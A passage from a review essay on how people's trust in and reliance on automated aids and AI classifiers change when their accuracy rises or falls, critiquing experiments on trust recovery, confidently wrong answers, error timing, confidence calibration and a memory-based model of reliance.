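Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, changed the accuracy of an automated aid in steps. Participants played geologists who judged soil samples by deciding whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares. The split was 51 to 49, and each image appeared for 1.2 seconds. The aid recommended an answer before each image.

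The task had six blocks of 50 images. For 45 people, the aid's accuracy fell by 10 points a block, from 100% to 50%. For another 53, it rose from 50% to 100%. The researchers told everyone that accuracy could vary between locations, but not when or how it would change. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every ten images.

When the aid got worse, trust rose slightly before it fell. When the aid got better, trust also fell, and kept falling even as the aid became nearly perfect. Trust followed a significantly different course in the two groups (p = .006), but the difference was small (partial eta squared = .04). The change from block to block across both groups was much larger (.24).

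Trust also fell in the group whose aid improved, which makes the fall in the group whose aid got worse harder to interpret. If trust drifts down over 300 dull trials regardless of the aid's accuracy, some of the second group's decline would have happened without a capability drop. A third group with an aid of constant accuracy would have shown how much of the decline to expect anyway.

Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to recover once people have used an unreliable system. In a second experiment, 49 people used an aid that improved from 70% to 100% accuracy, and their trust did rise over the first four blocks, which suggests that the starting accuracy matters. But during the first block, they trusted the 70% aid less than people in the earlier experiment had trusted the 50% aid, so a worse first impression can't be the whole explanation. Both groups whose aid improved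 had started with a poor one, so these results are about building trust from a poor start. Trust may recover differently after a good aid gets worse.

Participants also got no feedback on whether they or the aid had been right. They could judge the aid only by how often it agreed with their own judgment, which makes a drop in its accuracy look smaller. Suppose a person working alone would be right on 70% of the images, and her errors are unrelated to the aid's. She would agree with a perfect aid 70% of the time and with a 50% accurate one 50% of the time, so a 50-point drop in accuracy would lower agreement by only 20 points. Judging the aid by agreement may also explain why reliability affected trust more among people who were more confident in their own ability, since they had more reason to blame the aid for a disagreement.

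#### Reliance that changes while trust does not

In a follow-up study, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), people answered before they saw the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. The researchers recruited 139 people online and excluded those who got fewer than 56.7% of their first answers right, which left 40 in each group.

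This time, trust did not change significantly in either group, and its course did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .74). The course of reliance, the share of disagreements on which people switched to the aid's answer, did differ (p < .001). Reliance fell by about 3 points a block as the aid got worse and rose by about 2 points a block as it got better, though neither trend was significant alone. The accuracy of people's final answers followed the aid's accuracy more clearly.

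Switching could have fallen even if nobody noticed that the aid had got worse, so the fall doesn't show that people adjusted their behaviour to a change that didn't appear in their ratings. Suppose a person gets 70% of her first answers right and is less sure of the wrong ones. When the aid disagrees with her, she switches to its answer 60% of the time if she was wrong and 40% of the time if she was right. A perfect aid disagrees with her only when she is wrong, so she switches 60% of the time. With a 50% accurate aid, most disagreements occur when she was right, and her overall rate falls to 46%. That 14-point fall is about as large as the one in the experiment, even though she treats the aid's advice the same way throughout.

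Holland and colleagues could test this by counting switches separately for right and wrong first answers. If people had noticed the drop, they should have switched less often in both cases.

*CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for tracking trust while people use an AI system, also reports that trust often stays the same. In 16 of 25 cases where the machine's side got worse, the person's measured trust did not change, and this was true of both experts and non-experts. The measure covered only the next step of the interaction, so it would have missed a slower response. It also can't distinguish people who noticed the problem and tolerated it from people who didn't notice it.

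### A run of confidently wrong answers

People notice a decline more easily when they learn the outcome of every case. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) gave people this feedback and tested what happened after an AI failed badly and then returned to normal.

Participants saw 60 made-up trivia questions, each with an AI's answer and a confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and learned whether they had won. The AI was normally right 70% of the time, with scores of 45–85% when it was right and 20–55% when it was wrong. After ten questions, one group saw five wrong answers in a row with scores of 70–100%. The AI then performed as before for the remaining 45 questions.

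The five errors lowered people's bets by an estimated 1.4 cents. Other groups saw between one and nine such errors. The table compares their bets and judgements soon after the errors (up to question 40) with their later ones.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet, soon after | Average bet, later | Correct judgements, soon after | Correct judgements, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
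| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After five errors, people eventually judged the AI's answers almost as accurately as people who had seen none, but their bets did not recover. This caution cost them money. Someone who judges 90% of answers correctly gains 8 cents a question on average by betting the full 10 cents, but only about 4 cents by betting 5.3 cents.

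People were betting on their own judgement, although Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust in the AI. A person who was sure an answer was wrong could say so and bet 10 cents. Low bets therefore show that people doubted they could tell when the AI was right, which is closer to distrust of its confidence scores than of its answers. This could also explain why nine errors did not lower bets more than five did. During the longer run of errors, some people may have realised the AI was now usually wrong and started winning again by betting against it.

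Some lasting caution was reasonable too. An AI that is right 70% of the time has about a 0.2% chance of getting five particular answers in a row wrong. People who saw that happen had good reason to think the AI could break down, and they couldn't rule out that it would do so again.

Underconfidence reduced people's later earnings less than overconfidence did. People earned 4.2 cents a question after the AI gave five right answers with confidence scores of only 10–40%, compared with 4.0 cents after five confidently wrong answers and 5.2 cents when neither had happened.

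The researchers also mixed trivia with maths questions and made the AI confidently wrong on only one kind. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other, where the AI was as good as before. People lost more trust in the AI on the kind of question it had failed on, but more than half of the effect spread to the other kind. For the loan officer, the equivalent would be losing some trust in the classifier's home-loan recommendations because it had started to misjudge farm loans.

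### The timing and severity of a single error

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested whether the timing of an error affects trust, which it would not if people judged a system only by its share of successes. Each of the 364 participants saw an AI check 14 images, either for security threats on behalf of the military or for content harmful to children on social media. The AI either made no mistakes or misclassified one image, which was the first, the last or one chosen at random. Every mistake was a false alarm, and other people had rated the images beforehand to establish which false alarms were severe.

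Participants rated their trust once, at the end, on a five-point scale. Trust averaged 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. When the error was on the last image, trust averaged 2.72 if it was severe and 3.35 if it was mild. The significant comparisons were all in the military setting, where a severe last error left trust 0.91 points lower than a mild one (p < .001).

The evidence that late, severe errors have a special effect is weaker than it first appears. The main analysis included people who saw no error, for whom severity doesn't apply. When Freel and colleagues excluded them, the effects of severity (p = .043) and timing (p = .047) were barely significant, and the combined effect was not significant (p = .08). The 16 conditions had only about 23 people each.

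A late error might reduce trust because people give recent events more weight, which is the researchers' explanation. But people who saw the error first also saw 13 correct classifications before they rated the AI, so their trust had time to recover. One participant said they decided the AI was bad after the first image, then changed their mind as it got the rest right. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask every group for a rating straight after the error and again after another 13 correct classifications.

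All the groups that saw an error used an equally accurate AI, so differences in their trust can't reflect a drop in capability. These differences show that a single final rating can mislead, because a company could arrange a demonstration so that any errors come early, and people would leave with a better opinion of the same product. Freel and colleagues warn about this kind of manipulation.

### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

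A classifier's users get some warning if its confidence scores fall as it becomes less accurate. If the scores stay as high as before, the classifier becomes overconfident, and users who rely on the scores will follow too many wrong recommendations.

In *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, Meyers, Murry and colleagues, researchers connected with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, had 130 people check a classifier's labels on pictures of cats and dogs. In each of ten rounds, people had 15 seconds to correct a set of 15 labels, about three of which were wrong. A green border meant the classifier's confidence was at least 80%, and a yellow border meant it was lower. One version of the classifier showed high confidence whether it was right or wrong, while the other version's confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

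Afterwards, participants described the classifier in their own words. Those with the better-matched scores were more than four times as likely to say it was accurate when its confidence was high. They were also less likely to call it unreliable or say it needed more training. But their overall comments on its performance did not differ, so they seem to have learned when to trust the classifier without thinking it was better.

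*Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, by Harris, Capiola and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment by the same laboratory that varied classifiers' accuracy and confidence. People rated inaccurate classifiers with high confidence the least trustworthy, and did worst at the task with them. When a classifier was accurate, its confidence mattered less. This suggests that matching confidence to accuracy matters most after accuracy drops, although the experiment compared accurate and inaccurate classifiers and did not make an accurate one worse.

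Harris and colleagues tested whether the cause of an error matters when the classifier flags it. In every round, 5 of 15 labels were wrong, and the classifier flagged all five with yellow borders. Half of the 130 participants saw errors on cats and dogs, which the classifier was supposed to recognise, and the other half saw errors on squirrels and other small animals that it had not learned to classify.

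People who saw errors on unfamiliar animals said they understood better how the classifier worked (3.18 against 2.85 out of 5, p = .039), but they did not rate its performance higher or say they were more willing to rely on it. They corrected slightly fewer errors (4.25 against 4.57 out of five) and spent about half a second less on each. The researchers suggest that they may have become complacent. If so, people might be more comfortable with a classifier whose weakness they understand without using it any more safely.

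The flags in this experiment were also probably better than any real classifier's would be. They marked every error, like the hedges that Poelitz and colleagues placed only on wrong moves. One participant who worked out that only the yellow labels were wrong still checked every picture.

#### Telling people that the scores are wrong

People often fail to notice when an AI's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Each group had 42 people, who judged ten practice photographs, rated the AI, and then judged 30 more.

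In the first experiment, people never learned which answers were right. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised its underconfidence. Trust ratings did not differ between the groups, but people adopted the AI's advice 70% of the time when it was overconfident, 57% when its confidence scores were accurate, and 40% when it was underconfident. The AI improved their accuracy by about 12 points when its scores were accurate and by only about 7 points when they were too high or too low.

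In the second experiment, the researchers told people before the practice photographs whether the AI's scores were too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback during the practice. About three-quarters now recognised the mismatch. But people also trusted the AI's answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before. Compared with the first experiment, trust was about one standard deviation lower for the overconfident AI and about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower for the underconfident AI. Trust hardly changed for the AI with accurate scores, so the practice feedback alone probably didn't cause the fall.

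The loss of trust in the underconfident AI is especially odd. The explanation of "unconfident" gave the example of an AI that claims 70% confidence but is right 90% of the time, which should, if anything, have raised trust in its answers. People may have heard only that something was wrong with the AI and, like someone with all-or-none beliefs, trusted it less overall.

The warning did not improve people's decisions. They wrongly adopted the overconfident AI's advice less often but wrongly rejected it more often, and their gain in accuracy did not change significantly (7 points without the warning, 8 with it). Warning users that a classifier's scores have become too high may therefore reduce some trust that it still deserves. Also stating its current accuracy might limit that loss, though Li and colleagues told people the AI's overall accuracy after the practice, and trust in its answers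 still fell.

### A memory-based model of reliance

The Beta rule gives old and new cases equal weight, which makes little sense after a system has changed. People might instead give more weight to the cases they remember best, which are often the recent ones. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in a computer model of reliance.

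The model stores each experience as a situation, a choice and an outcome. An experience *i* is easier to recall if it happened often or recently:

$$A_i = \ln\Bigl(\sum_j t_j^{-d}\Bigr) + \text{noise}$$

Here *t* is the time since each occurrence, and *d*, set at 0.5, controls how fast memories fade. An occurrence one unit of time ago adds 1 to the sum, and one 25 units ago adds 0.2. The model predicts what will happen next by averaging the outcomes of similar past situations, giving more weight to those that are easier to recall.

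The simulated task was to find a target in images from drones. On each of 143 trials, the simulated user chose help from either an automated assistant, which responded at once but was right only 70% of the time, or a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds. The display gave clues to whether the assistant would be right, such as the age of its data and the number of sensors that had detected the target. The simulated user chose the source with the shorter expected search time.

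Lebiere and colleagues developed the model with data from 16 people who did this task. Those people rated the assistant's reliability at 74–82%, depending on the clues they saw, and the model estimated 77–81%. This is a good match, but the model has yet to predict data that its developers had not already used.

#### What the model predicts after a disruption

The researchers then simulated an attack that lowered the assistant's overall reliability from 70% to about 63%. They either spread the extra failures over the whole session or concentrated the same number in the first or middle third. The table shows how often the simulated user chose the commander.

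| Extra failures | Age of data shown | Number of sensors shown | Both shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 32% | 19% |
| Spread over the session | 40% | 40% | 27% |
| In the first third | 49% | 49% | 34% |

Failures in the middle third had about the same effect as failures spread over the session. The researchers conclude that early failures do more damage because the user has not yet built up trust.

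A simpler possible explanation is that these percentages are averages over the whole session, and early failures leave more trials in which the user can react. On average, about 119 trials follow a failure in the first third, while about 71 follow a failure in the middle third or at a random moment. Even if every failure changed the user's choices by the same amount for the rest of the session, early failures would change the average most, and middle and random failures would change it about equally. Comparing choices the same number of trials after a failure would show whether early failures do more harm.

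This also means the model doesn't contradict the finding that late errors hurt trust more. Freel and colleagues took one rating at the end, when a late error was still fresh, whereas the simulation added up choices over a whole session, so an early failure could affect more of them.

The model predicts that reliance will recover slowly after a disruption, because memories of failure fade but still affect the user's choices alongside new successes. Avoidance can slow recovery further, because a user who chooses the commander learns nothing about whether the assistant has improved. A loan officer who sees the classifier's recommendations even when she overrides them can learn more about whether it has improved, at least for the loans she approves.

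Lebiere and colleagues also simulated an assistant that was unusually reliable in the first third of the session and then returned to normal. When the display showed the age of the data, the rate at which the user chose the commander fell from 28% to 16%. Much of the shift came on trials where the assistant was likely to be wrong. A good start might lead people to rely too much on a system after it gets worse, though these averages include the period when the assistant really was better.

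The model's predictions about people's beliefs are less clear. The text reports that the user's estimate of the assistant's reliability fell significantly after early failures, but the published table gives estimates of 81–83%, slightly higher than without disruption. If the table is right, the simulated user relied on the assistant less without thinking it less reliable. All of these results come from simulations, and only an experiment with people can show whether they hold.

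### Whether the wording changes the response to a drop

A direct test would show some people the chance that each recommendation is right and others the chance that it is wrong, and then make the classifier worse. No known experiment has done this, though one may exist.

The closest evidence comes from *Missing Pieces*, in which gig drivers used an AI decision aid that presented its uncertainty in different ways. Before drivers used the aid, their trust depended on how it presented its uncertainty. Afterwards, their trust still depended on the presentation, but also on whether the aid's estimate had seemed accurate on the first day. The researchers did not deliberately lower the aid's accuracy, so the study can't show whether any presentation protected trust after accuracy dropped.

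A proper experiment would need four groups, pairing each of the two wordings with either constant or falling accuracy. The groups with constant accuracy would show any general drift in trust, like the one that Rittenberg and colleagues may have encountered. The experiment would also need many participants. Suppose the "chance wrong" wording lowers initial trust by 6 points and people then update as the two loan officers did. Their trust would fall by 3 points less than it would with the other wording when accuracy drops. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, the experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which would come entirely from the lower initial trust.

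The result would also depend on whether the scores fall with the classifier's accuracy. If they don't, people have to discover the drop from the classifier's errors under either wording. If they do, the change could look larger in one display than in the other. When confidence falls from 95% to 60%, the chance of being right drops by about a third, but the chance of being wrong rises eightfold, from 5% to 40%. People who pay attention to such ratios might notice the drop sooner in the "chance wrong" display. Their trust would then fall further, even though they had seen the possibility of error from the beginning.
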